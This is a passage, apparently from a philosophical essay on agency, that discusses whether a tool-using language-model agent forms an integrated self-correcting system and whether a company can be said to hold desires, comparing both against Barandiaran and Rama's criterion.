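| Company | Often | Often | Usually | Disputed |

Whether the language-model agent is integrated is disputed because the answer depends on where one draws its boundary. An error message from a tool changes the model's next command, and that command changes what the tool does, so the model and tools together form a self-correcting system, like a thermostat. But the tools and memory don't usually adjust on their own, so one could reasonably say that all the integration is inside the model.

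The company's mental states are disputed for a different reason. An interpretationist can attribute a desire for market share to a company if this predicts its prices and advertising well. A realist may reply that all the representing happens in the minds of its staff, or in documents that have meaning only because people read them. The company might meet Barandiaran and Rama's criterion better than the language-model agent does, since it recruits its own staff and pays for its own supplies. Anyone who thinks a desire must belong to a single mind would find that result odd.
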